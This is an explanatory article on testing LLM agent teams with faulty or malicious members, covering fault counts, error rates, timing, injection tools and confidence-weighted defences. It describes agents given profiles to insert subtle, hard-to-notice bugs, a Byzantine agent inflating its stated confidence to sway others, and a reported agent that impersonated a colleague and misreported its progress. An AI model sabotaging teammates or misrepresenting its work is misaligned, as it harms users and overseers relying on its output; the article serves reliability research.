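# Testing LLM agent teams with several faulty agents: setting their number, error rates and timing

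## What a faulty agent is and what a test must set

An LLM agent team is a group of programs, each driven by a large language model (LLM), that exchange messages to complete one task. The model generates text, and it becomes an agent when surrounding software feeds it context, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and tracks what has happened so far. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call that software the harness and define an agent as a model plus its harness. Developers put agents into teams because a single model can take in only a limited amount of information at once, and because several agents can work in parallel or check each other. But as in human organisations, one member can do bad work and the others can build on it.

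Researchers study the problem by fault injection, which means deliberately making part of a team produce wrong output and measuring how much worse the team does. Many of these experiments make only one agent faulty and keep it faulty in the same way for the whole run. A working team can have several faulty agents, so the result of such an experiment depends heavily on the designer's choice of how many agents are faulty, how wrong they are, and when.

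### How teams pass messages

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM team to a set of computers cooperating over a network. In both, each member works from local information, members coordinate by sending messages, several work at the same time, and any of them can fail. For testing, it matters that the comparison fits less well when it comes to how members fail, because classical theory often assumes well-defined failures, such as a machine crashing, while an agent can fail by sending a fluent, well-formatted paragraph that is false.

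Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents one commercial version, an experimental feature of the company's coding tool. One session leads the team, creates tasks and starts the other sessions. These teammates claim tasks from a shared list and write to each other through mailboxes, which are files on disk.

Who can write to whom varies a good deal between teams. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, sort teams into three structures:

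- In a linear team, messages go one way along a chain, A → B → C. Self-collaboration, a code-writing system with an analyst, a coder and a tester, works like this.
- In a flat team, agents talk in both directions and nobody is in charge, A ↔ B ↔ C. Camel is a two-agent case, in which a "User" agent keeps asking an "Assistant" agent for improvements.
- A hierarchical team mixes one-way and two-way links, A → (B ↔ C). In the debate system MAD, two debaters argue and a judge produces the final answer.

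The team's structure determines which agents can notice a mistake. If the coder in a chain writes a bug, only the agents after the coder can catch it. In a fully connected flat team of five, each agent can write to the four others, so a wrong message can reach everyone at once, and everyone can also object to it. That team has 20 one-way links, compared with four in a chain of five. A judge sees rival answers to the same question side by side.

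These labels are less precise than they seem. Huang and colleagues formally define a flat team as one in which every agent has a link to every other, and a hierarchical team as a tree in which every agent except the top one has exactly one incoming link. A team with two debaters who answer each other is therefore not a tree. Other papers classify teams differently. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses six workflow shapes, including voting and feedback loops. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) includes "independent" teams, which showed no error correction. A test report that describes a team only as "hierarchical" doesn't specify which messages the faulty agent could send, or to whom.

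### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people have to be able to trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which are near-synonyms in everyday English. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure is the event in which the service the system delivers deviates from the correct one. For an agent team, a failure is a task result that violates the specification.

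Wang and colleagues apply the same distinction to LLM agents, using an example from a publicly released run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault is the decision to rename the account instead of looking Alex up in the directory. The errors are the false account name and the false record in the agent's context that Alex had received the question. The failure is that the run ended with nothing copied and no server running.

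Many errors never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The system may contain redundancy that stops the error, or the incorrect part of the state may go unused or be overwritten before it is needed. In a team, a tester may fix the coder's bug, or a message may contain a false sentence that no later step uses. An experimenter therefore cannot infer the damage from the number of injected errors and has to run the team to the end.

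Which of the three words applies also depends on where one draws the boundary. When an analyst agent hands over a wrong specification, that is a failure of the analyst but an external fault for the coder who receives it. The coder's program will be wrong even though the coder did its job properly. The fault count, f, is the number of agents, out of the N in the team, in which a fault originates at a given moment. It excludes agents whose output is wrong only because of a fault elsewhere, since counting them would mix up causes and consequences.

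A faulty agent is a team member that produces wrong output more often than it would in normal operation, by accident or by design. The worst case is a Byzantine agent, which may deviate from its protocol in any way, including by sending conflicting messages to different peers.

Usage in the literature is looser, which changes how many agents count as faulty. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call an agent Byzantine if it passes on unreliable information in some round. Within that group, "faulty" agents follow the protocol but get things wrong, and "adversarial" agents ignore the protocol. Their seven-member test team has two faulty agents and one adversarial agent. The two faulty agents are weaker models. About a quarter of their initial answers to mathematics problems were right, compared with about four fifths for the strong models. Under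 the definition given above, a weak model performing at its usual level is not faulty, because it is not erring more than normal. The team therefore has one faulty agent by that definition, rather than the three that Lee and colleagues count as Byzantine.

### The settings

A test of a team with faulty agents must set at least seven things. The table lists them with the defaults of Huang and colleagues, whose experiment is a clear example of a single-fault test.

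| Setting | What the tester has to state | Default of Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Team size, N | Number of agents | 2 to 5, depending on the system |
| Fault count, f | Number of faulty agents at a given moment | 1 |
| Placement | Which roles are faulty | A working role, such as the coder |
| Fault type | What kind of wrong output | Semantic errors (well-formed output that does the wrong thing) |
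| Error share | How much of the faulty agent's output is wrong | One fifth of the lines or sentences in every message |
| Timing | When faults start and stop | The whole run |
| Dependence | Whether agents tend to go wrong together | Does not arise with one faulty agent |

Team size can affect performance even when no agent is deliberately made faulty. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested teams of one to nine agents without deliberately faulty members, and with Gemini-2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. Comparing how small and large teams handle faults therefore requires a fault-free baseline at each size. Without one, losses from ordinary coordination overhead will be mistaken for vulnerability to faults.

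Huang and colleagues hold f at one to avoid interference, which is sensible because with two faulty agents it is hard to tell which of them did the damage. But one faulty agent is half the team in Camel and only a fifth of it in MetaGPT, a simulated software company with five roles. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) keeps the team at seven and varies the number of malicious agents from one to six. Older engineering fields write the number of faults into the requirements. Avižienis and colleagues mention aerospace specifications of the form "fail-operational/fail-safe", which require the system to keep working after a first fault and stay safe after a second.

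The choice of which agent to make faulty can affect a team's score even when everything else is held constant. Huang and colleagues found that Camel scored 29.3 out of 100 on code generation with a faulty Assistant and 25.3 with a faulty User. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In both systems, the fault did more harm in the agent that hands out the work, but two systems and gaps of four or five points only suggest a general pattern and don't establish one.

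The type of fault covers both what goes wrong and where. A wrong answer can come from the model itself, from a malicious instruction, or from a tool that returned bad output. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects only tool faults, at the boundary between the agent and the servers that run its tools. A team could do well on that test and badly on Huang and colleagues' without the two results contradicting each other.

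The same work on tool faults argues that timing should be a separate setting, because an evaluation has to model how failures evolve as well as what fails. A fault may be permanent, occur once and clear, or come and go. Timing also affects what counts as more than one fault. Avižienis and colleagues count two successive faults as multiple faults if their errors are present in the system at the same time. An agent that misled the team in round one and then recovered, and a different agent that goes wrong in round four, can therefore count as multiple faults even though f was never above one at any moment.

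A test with only one faulty agent cannot vary whether agents' faults depend on one another. Yu and colleagues distinguish a wrong input that goes to every agent sharing that input from one injected at a single agent. Real teams can come to share faults in many ways. In Anthropic's agent teams, for instance, a teammate runs on the lead's current model unless someone sets another, so every member may have that model's blind spots.

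### How much of the output is wrong

Huang and colleagues describe how faulty an agent is with two rates. Their tool AutoInject, which inserts errors into an agent's messages, controls each rate separately. The message error rate, P_m, is the probability that a given message from the faulty agent contains injected errors. The within-message error rate, P_e, is the share of lines or sentences in such a message that are wrong. Their defaults are P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2.

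From these one can work out the error share, the fraction of the agent's whole output that is wrong. Suppose the agent sends M messages of L lines each. On average P_m × M of them contain errors, and each of those has P_e × L wrong lines. Dividing the wrong lines by all M × L lines gives

error share = P_m × P_e = 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2.

The error-to-function ratio is the wrong part divided by the correct part, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one wrong line for every four correct ones.

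The share of corrupted messages times P_e equals the overall share of wrong lines only when messages are equally long. Suppose an agent sends one message of 10 lines and one of 90, and corrupts one of them at P_e = 0.2. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the true share is 0.18 if the long message is corrupted and 0.02 if the short one is. Coding agents send both short acknowledgements and long files, so a tester who wants to report an error share should count the wrong lines rather than use the product.

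The product also hides how errors are spread across messages. An agent with one bad line in five in every message and an agent with one entirely bad message in five both have an error share of 0.2, but they present a colleague reading their messages with quite different detection problems. A test should therefore report P_m and P_e as well as the share, and state the unit. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sets its "fault intensity" per tool call, with a medium level at which 15–20% of calls fail. That number looks like an error share of 0.2 but measures something else, since one failed call may spoil all of an agent's later output or none of it.

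Injected errors add to the ones agents already make. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Self-collaboration scored 76.2 out of 100 on code generation with nothing injected, so almost a quarter of the tasks failed without a deliberately faulty agent in the team. If, for illustration, an agent normally gets 5% of its lines wrong and injection replaces a random fifth of all its lines with wrong ones, the remaining four fifths still carry their usual errors. The total share of wrong lines is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the error-to-function ratio is about 0.32 instead of the 0.25 from injected errors alone. The agents without injected errors would also get 5% of their lines wrong. A "single-fault" run therefore has one injected fault, but may also contain others that nobody recorded.

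### A running example with five agents

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a team has five agents. In each run, each agent has a 0.10 probability of being faulty, independently of the others, and a faulty agent stays faulty for the whole run. The team completes its task with probability 0.90 if no agent is faulty, 0.80 if one is, 0.50 if two are, and 0.20 if three or more are. Testing this team with one faulty agent would show a modest drop, from 0.90 to 0.80. Extrapolating linearly from that result would predict 0.70 with two faulty agents, but the probability in this example is 0.50.

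How often does the second faulty agent turn up? Start with one particular pair, say agents 1 and 2. The probability that both are faulty and the other three are not is 0.10² × 0.90³ = 0.00729. Five agents form ten different pairs, so the probability of exactly two faulty agents is 10 × 0.00729 = 0.0729. The same reasoning for any number k of faulty agents in a team of N, each faulty with probability p, gives the binomial distribution:

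P(f = k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of N.

For the five-agent team, no agent is faulty in 59.0% of runs, exactly one is faulty in 32.8%, and two or more are faulty in 8.1%. Only the 41.0% of runs with at least one faulty agent show how the team handles faults, and 20% of those (0.081 / 0.410) have two or more.

Now let the team grow and keep everything else the same.

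| Team size | No faulty agent | Exactly one | Two or more | Two or more, among runs with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 32.8% | 8.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 41% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 60.8% | 69% |

A run with 20 agents has two faulty ones on average, so a run with exactly one has fewer than average. Avižienis and colleagues define coverage as how well the situations in a test represent those the system will meet in operation. Testing a team with no faulty agents and then with one covers 92% of runs for the five-agent team and 39% for the twenty-agent team. The simplest reason single-fault tests cover less as teams grow is that more runs have several faulty agents, which requires no assumption about how faulty agents affect each other.

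The estimate requires an assumption about p, the probability that an agent is faulty. When faults are rare, the share of faulty runs with two or more faulty agents is roughly (N − 1) × p / 2 for a team of N agents, so it rises with both p and team size. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.10, the share is 2% for five agents and 9% for twenty. A single-fault test would then cover most faulty runs in either team, as long as the agents fail independently.

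## One faulty agent with adjustable error rates

The five-agent example assumed that a team with one faulty agent completes 80% of its tasks. To measure that figure for a real team, a tester needs a way to make one agent err at a known rate. Huang and colleagues built two tools for making an agent faulty, AutoTransform and AutoInject, and tried both on six teams, two for each structure.

The linear teams were MetaGPT and Self-collaboration. The flat ones were Camel and SPP, in which a single model plays two to five characters. The hierarchical ones were MAD and AgentVerse, a four-agent system in which a critic checks the work of a solver. There were four tasks, all scored from 0 to 100:

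- HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, and a solution passes or fails.
- CIAR has 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps.
- CommonMT supplied 100 Chinese sentences with ambiguous words, for translation into English.
- FairEval has 80 pairs of chatbot answers, and the team has to pick the one that human judges preferred.

Self-collaboration and SPP only wrote code, while the other four teams did every task. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the main comparisons, and only on GPT-3.5 in the error-rate experiments.

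The main experiments make only one agent faulty at a time, to avoid interference between faults. The faulty agent is always one that does the actual work, such as the coder, and the other agents are not told about the fault. The scores therefore don't measure how a second fault would combine with the first.

### Two ways to make an agent wrong

AutoTransform changes the agent's profile, the standing instructions that give the model its role. GPT-3.5 identifies the agent's task from the profile, lists errors that the other agents would be unlikely to notice, and rewrites the profile so that the agent makes such errors while still appearing to do its job. The agent then runs on the new profile and produces the errors itself.

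AutoInject leaves the profile alone and edits what the agent sends:

1. The agent writes a message as usual.
2. With probability P_m, AutoInject selects the message for corruption.
3. It picks a share P_e of the lines or sentences in that message.
4. GPT-3.5 gets each of these lines, along with the task and the type of error wanted, and writes a wrong version. For code, a semantic error makes the program return wrong results, and a syntactic error breaks the grammar of the language, for example by dropping a colon.
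5. AutoInject swaps in the wrong lines and passes the message on.

At the default settings, P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, a ten-line function always reaches the other agents with two rewritten lines.

Only AutoInject controls the error rate, because ordinary software sets how many lines change. Under AutoTransform, the number depends on what the model generates. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents with a malicious profile sometimes failed to produce errors. As the conversation grew longer, they lost track of the instruction and followed other agents' requests for corrections. Being told to make subtle errors could also lead them to make none. GPT-4o followed the malicious profile more reliably. AutoInject therefore did more damage than AutoTransform with GPT-3.5, but less with GPT-4o.

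This makes AutoTransform awkward for comparing models, since a team's loss depends partly on how well its model carries out instructions to sabotage. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the linear MetaGPT team with newer open-weight models and gave its engineer a malicious profile. They tried AutoTransform first, but it frequently produced inconsistent or ambiguous profiles, so they used a single handwritten one throughout. The malicious profile made no difference to the HumanEval score with the smallest Qwen 3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters), which failed most of the problems anyway. With the largest they tested (27 billion), which could insert a subtle bug when told to, the score fell from 97.6 to 43.9.

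AutoInject also has limits. It sets the number of rewritten lines, but GPT-3.5 may occasionally rewrite a line without breaking it. The agent whose messages AutoInject corrupts remains honest and competent, so if another agent points out a bug, it will try to fix the bug, and AutoInject may then corrupt the fix.

### Losses by structure and by task

In the abstract of the published paper, Huang and colleagues report a performance drop of 5.5% for hierarchical teams, 10.5% for flat ones and 23.7% for linear ones. In the conclusion of a preprint of the same paper, they give 23.6% and 22.6% for hierarchical teams. These figures can both be right. Those in the abstract cover all four tasks, while those in the preprint's conclusion match the losses on code generation alone, relative to the fault-free score, with GPT-3.5 only and one figure for each fault method. Another version of the preprint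 has a third set in its abstract (9.2%, 26.0% and 31.2%), so a figure for the drop in hierarchical teams is hard to interpret without its tasks, unit and model.

Losses in points differ a good deal from losses as a percentage of the original score. On code generation with GPT-3.5, the hierarchical teams averaged 67.4 without faults and 51.5 under AutoInject, a loss of 15.9 points, or 23.6%. The linear teams lost 29.3 points and the flat teams 31.7, so flat teams did worse than linear ones, the reverse of the order in the abstract. Huang and colleagues describe their ranking as consistent across models and fault methods, but this claim is about averages over the four tasks and doesn't hold for each task separately.

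Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. In MAD, the faulty agent is one of two debaters working on the same question, so the judge still has a sound answer to choose from. In MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, the faulty agent is the only coder. A linear team with two coders might do much better, and a debate in which both debaters are faulty might do much worse. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in the systems' prompts and roles may account for some of the gaps between structures. With only two systems per structure, averaging can't remove much of that variation.

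They report the largest drop, 24.7%, for code generation. With GPT-3.5, the average translation score fell only from 69.1 without faults to 67.9 under AutoInject. They attribute the difference to the rigour that code demands, since one wrong line can ruin a program but an odd choice of words doesn't ruin a translation. The scoring probably adds to the difference, because HumanEval gives no credit for a function that is nearly right, whereas the translation metric gives partial credit for sentences close to a reference. The harm done by an error share of 0.2 therefore depends on how the task scores partly correct work.

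### The three error-rate experiments

To see how the amount of error affects results, Huang and colleagues ran AutoInject on code generation at eight combinations of P_m and P_e. In the first experiment, they raised P_m and kept P_e at 0.2. In the second, they raised P_e and kept P_m at 0.2. In the third, they raised P_e with every message corrupted. The error share in the table is P_m times P_e, which assumes messages of equal length. Self-collaboration has its own column because it behaves differently from the rest.

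| P_m | P_e | Error share | Average of six teams | Self-collaboration | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | – | 0 | 64.7 | 76.2 | 62.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 60.6 | 68.3 | 59.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 52.9 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 55.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 38.8 |
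| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 29.9 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 23.6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that increasing the number of faulty messages hurts a team more than increasing the errors in each one. The fairest check compares settings with the same error share. At a share of 0.12, the six teams average 47.5 when the errors are spread over 60% of messages and 53.8 when they are packed into 20%, as the claim predicts. At a share of 0.08, the averages are practically equal, 52.9 and 53.0, but only because Self-collaboration scored 26.8 points higher with the errors spread out. Each of the other five teams did worse with the errors spread out, at both shares.

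It is unclear why Self-collaboration shows the opposite pattern. It scored 39.0 with a fifth of messages corrupted and 40.9 with all of them corrupted at half the density, which is odd enough to justify a rerun. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 4 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) ≈ 0.039), and individual scores are weak evidence. The agreement among five of the six teams is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

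The paper also reports that raising P_m had a smaller effect than raising P_e did when P_m was 1.0, which seems to contradict the headline claim. Raising P_m from 0.2 to 0.6, with P_e at 0.2, lowered the score by 13 points, and the same increase in P_e, with every message corrupted, lowered it by 16. But the increase in P_m added 0.08 to the error share, while the increase in P_e added 0.40, so five times as many additional wrong lines reduced the score by only about a quarter more. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two changes also start from different scores, 60.6 and 39.2, but it gives no reason to reject the headline claim.

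Why would the spread matter? One reason is simply how many runs the fault reaches. If the faulty agent sends M messages in a run and AutoInject selects each independently, the probability that it corrupts at least one is

P(at least one corrupted message) = 1 − (1 − P_m)^M.

With P_m = 0.2, the chance that at least one message is corrupted is 20% for an agent that sends one message and 67% for an agent that sends five. In the linear team of McAllister and colleagues, each role sends exactly one message. A faulty coder in that team would leave four runs in five untouched, so the team cannot lose more than a fifth of its score, however bad the corrupted messages are. In their slides, Huang and colleagues describe errors within a single message as having "a bottleneck". Part of that bottleneck may come from holding P_m at 0.2. When every message is corrupted, the two increases in P_e lower the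 score by 9 and 7 points.

Another likely reason is that P_m also applies to corrections. When a colleague spots a bug and the agent sends a fix, the fix arrives intact with probability 1 − P_m, which is four times in five at P_m = 0.2 and never at P_m = 1.0. With P_e at 0.6, Camel, which relies on the "User" agent asking for improvements, scored 56.1 when a fifth of its Assistant's messages contained errors and 10.4 when all of them did. The default, P_m = 1.0, thus describes an agent that can never send a correct fix, which is a severe assumption for an accidental fault but a more natural one for an attacker.

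### When more errors do less harm

In the second experiment, three teams scored higher at P_e = 0.6 than at 0.4: MetaGPT by 4.3 points, and Self-collaboration and MAD by 2.4 each. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that other agents notice a message full of errors more easily and ask for a correction. That could well happen, but the gains are only seven, four and four problems out of 164. In the third experiment, where every message was corrupted, all six teams scored lower at 0.6 than at 0.4, perhaps because noticing an error doesn't help much when the correction is bound to contain new ones.

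The comparison of error types better supports the idea that visible errors do less harm. At the default rates, the average score was 47.8 with syntactic errors and 39.2 with semantic ones. Self-collaboration runs its code through an external compiler, which catches syntactic errors. It scored 75.6 with these errors, close to its fault-free 76.2, but only 40.9 with semantic errors. SPP and AgentVerse, however, scored lower with syntactic errors than with semantic ones (28.7 against 34.8 for SPP, and 43.3 against 49.4 for AgentVerse). A comment can also make an error harder to notice, even when the code itself is unchanged. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, the agents noticed a bug in a function without comments but accepted the same code when it came with a comment that somebody had corrected it.

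In some settings, injected errors raised the score above the fault-free level. The largest gain Huang and colleagues report is 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on text evaluation. With GPT-4o, the largest is 4.2%, for MAD on code. They offer two explanations. The first is double checking, as in a Camel run where the Assistant had written a faulty Fibonacci function and AutoInject added another mistake just below the original one. The User agent noticed the injected mistake and asked for a correction, and the Assistant fixed both. The second is divergent thinking. Debaters that run on the same model can end up repeating each other, and a strange message may break the repetition.

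These gains need careful interpretation. FairEval has 80 items, so a 12.1% gain means between four and ten more correct answers, depending on whether the percentage is relative or in points. Huang and colleagues list eleven combinations of task, team, model and fault method in which errors helped. Nine are in translation or text evaluation, where faults did little harm anyway, and all eleven involve Camel, MAD or AgentVerse, whose agents can answer each other. On code generation, Camel still lost more than half its score at the default settings, despite the Fibonacci example. Longer conversations did not prevent this loss, as Camel's failed runs averaged 11.6 rounds with injection and 9.8 without.

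A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to faults. McAllister and colleagues saw a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model improve from 30.5 to 40.2 when its engineer got the malicious profile. They suggest that the more detailed instructions kept a small, easily distracted model on the coding task. A higher score with a faulty member is therefore a reason to check first whether the fault-free team was underperforming. In the double-checking case, rechecking the code might have produced the same gain without an injected error.

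### Which role is faulty

MetaGPT and Camel both scored four or five points lower with a fault in the agent that assigns the work than with one in the agent that carries it out. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agents further down following instructions and rarely questioning them. Camel's Assistant, for instance, is meant to do what the User asks, so it struggles to recognise a bad request.

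The gap in MetaGPT is only eight problems out of 164. According to the text, this experiment used AutoTransform, but the scores for the faulty coder and the faulty Assistant, 26.8 and 29.3, are identical to the AutoInject scores at default rates. If the scores for the other two roles do come from AutoTransform, each comparison changes the fault method along with the role. The experiment is weak evidence that a bad specification does more damage than bad code, though the idea is reasonable. A cleaner version would inject the same kind of error at the same P_m and P_e in both roles.

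### Repairs and newer models

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies, each modelled on one of the fault tools. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile to check incoming messages for deliberate errors. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts messages and rewrites those it judges faulty. On code generation, AutoInject lowered Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 40.9. The Challenger raised it to 72.0, recovering 88% of the lost points, and the Inspector raised it to 67.7, recovering 76%. For Camel, the Challenger recovered only 33% and the Inspector 45%. The two remedies together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

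The Challenger prompt includes a warning to the agents that a vicious agent is taking part, which was true in every run behind these recovery figures. In a team with no faulty member, the warning would be false and might lead agents to reject good work, so the remedy also needs to be tested on such teams.

McAllister and colleagues found a larger recovery with a newer model when they let a quality-assurance agent flag problems and added a "Fixer" at the end of the chain that could edit the code. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the malicious engineer lowered the team's performance by 0.6 points instead of 53.7. They infer that the weakness Huang and colleagues saw in linear teams may come from the lack of a correction stage rather than from the one-way chain. They tested only short programming problems with one compromised role, and leave open what happens when the architect upstream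 is malicious too, or when more than one agent is.

The original scores came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are old models by now. Huang and colleagues expected other models to give broadly similar results, but in McAllister and colleagues' experiments the damage from one malicious coder ranged from nothing to more than half the team's score, depending on the model and on whether anyone could repair the code. A figure such as 5.5% or 23.7% is therefore a poor guide to a team built today.

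The design has lasted better, and Yu and colleagues still inject errors by editing agents' text, with an instruction to make the smallest fluent change that introduces the error and leave everything else alone. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes several other injection tools for agents, including AgentChaos, which alters the model's responses, and MAS-FIRE, which covers communication faults within a broader taxonomy of what can go wrong in a team.

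## One to six malicious agents in a team of seven

Huang and colleagues used one faulty agent and varied how much of its output was wrong. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026), Lifan Zheng and colleagues instead varied the number of malicious agents from one to six in networks of seven. They report that LLM agents still reach good answers with six malicious members, well beyond a limit that computer scientists proved in 1982.

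The published tables give results for LLM agents only at six malicious agents out of seven and at 14 out of 15. They don't show how results change as the number rises from one to six, so they can't establish that one faulty agent in seven is hardly worth testing. Interpreting the results also depends heavily on what "malicious" means in these experiments.

### Malicious agents that are only weaker

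The malicious agents run on weaker models than the honest ones. In one set of experiments, the honest agents use GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones GPT-3.5-turbo. In another, the honest agents use LLaMA 3.1 and the malicious ones LLaMA 3, both with eight billion parameters. All agents get the same prompt, which for mathematics is an instruction to a "helpful assistant" to solve the problem step by step. It contains no instruction to lie or to send different answers to different neighbours. Like the weak models in Lee and colleagues' team, the malicious agents err no more than they normally would.

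Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly. The mathematics questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The safety questions come from XSTest. In the GPT experiments, these are all harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. A third task, CommonsenseQA, tests everyday knowledge.

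There are three accuracy measures:

- Initial agent accuracy is the share of individual answers that are right before the agents exchange anything.
- Final agent accuracy is the same share after the fault-tolerance step.
- Round-level accuracy is the share of questions on which the team's joint answer is right.

If the honest agent were always right and the six malicious ones always wrong, initial accuracy would be 1/7, or 14.3%. In the pilot experiment on mathematics, it averaged 67% across the network shapes. If the honest agent was always right, the malicious agents were right about 61% of the time on average ((7 × 0.667 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.61). With an honest agent that is always right and six others that are each right 60% of the time, independently, a majority vote would be right 82% of the time. The pilot teams, whose agents saw their neighbours' answers and could revise their own, got 79%.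 Copies of one model probably repeat each other's mistakes, so 82% is probably too high, but the mathematics result can be explained without assuming that the agents were especially sceptical of their neighbours' answers.

The XSTest results are better evidence that LLM agents can correct each other. Initial accuracy averaged 29%. In a star-shaped network with the honest agent at the centre, accuracy rose from 34% to 94% after the exchange, so the weaker agents often accepted a better answer when they saw one. With the honest agent at the edge, where only the central agent could see its answers, final accuracy was 34% and the team got one question in ten right.

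### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng and colleagues then added a method that gives more weight to confident agents. It needs a confidence score for every answer, which they obtained in two ways. The prompt-level probe asks the agent to state a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The hidden-level probe reads the model's internal activations instead:

1. It takes the activations at one layer of the model and averages them over all the tokens (word fragments) of the answer.
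2. It compresses the resulting list of numbers, typically 4,096 of them, to 256.
3. A classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these 256 numbers into a probability that the answer is right. That probability is the confidence score.

On test data, the best classifiers distinguished right answers from wrong ones 84–85% of the time for mathematics, 93–95% for safety and 75–78% for common sense.

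Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. Next, the protocol picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

The table gives the results with six malicious agents out of seven. The first four columns of numbers show how many of the ten questions the team got right, without weighting (the pilot) and with stated confidence. The last column shows how many of the seven agents ended with the right answer under the hidden-level probe.

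| Network shape | Maths, pilot | Maths, stated confidence | Safety, pilot | Safety, stated confidence | Agents right, hidden-level probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Star, honest centre | 9 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Layered | 7 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Random | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tree | 7 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Chain | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Star, honest edge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

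With stated confidence, the average rose from 7.9 to 9.6 questions on mathematics but fell from 5.0 to 2.9 on safety, although the questions and models were the same. With the hidden-level probe, the team's joint answer was right on all ten questions in every shape and on every task, including with 14 malicious agents out of 15. The models and questions also differed between the two probes, so this comparison can't show that reading activations made the difference. Ten questions is also a small sample. A method that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in twenty attempts.

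The last column follows from the adoption rule. In the LLaMA experiments, initial accuracy is exactly one in seven, so the honest agent was right and the other six wrong on every question. If the honest agent also has the highest confidence, its neighbours copy its answer and the other agents don't. That gives seven right answers in a complete graph, three in a chain with the honest agent away from the ends, and two when it is at the edge of a star. Final agent accuracy therefore depends mostly on how many neighbours the honest agent has.

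The rule also makes the number of faulty agents nearly irrelevant compared with their confidence. Six agents that give the same wrong answer with confidence 0.80 have an average confidence of 0.80, the same as one such agent, so an honest agent at 0.90 outranks them all. But suppose six honest agents are at 0.90 and one faulty agent gives a wrong answer at 0.95. In a complete graph, every honest agent then has a more confident neighbour and switches to the wrong answer. When agents state their own confidence, a Byzantine agent can write 1.00. The hidden-level probe makes this harder, but it requires trustworthy access to every agent's model internals, which an attacker who controls an agent could withhold.

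### The 3f + 1 bound

The limit that LLM agents are supposed to exceed comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, the commander included, may be a traitor. A solution has to guarantee that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent. When senders fully control what their messages say, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. With f traitors among N generals, that means

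N ≥ 3f + 1.

Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 must obey a loyal commander and can't tell the two cases apart, so Lieutenant 1 must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Adding a fourth general solves this problem because each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority.

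A team of seven can tolerate two Byzantine agents, since 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, while tolerating three would require ten. The guarantee for two assumes that all seven can write to each other directly. In a chain, a single malicious agent in the middle controls everything that passes between the two ends, so Lamport and colleagues could offer no guarantee for that case. For sparse networks, theorists set limits on the number of faulty agents per neighbourhood. Unforgeable signatures on messages remove the requirement that more than two-thirds of the agents be sound, because a malicious agent can no longer misreport what another agent said.

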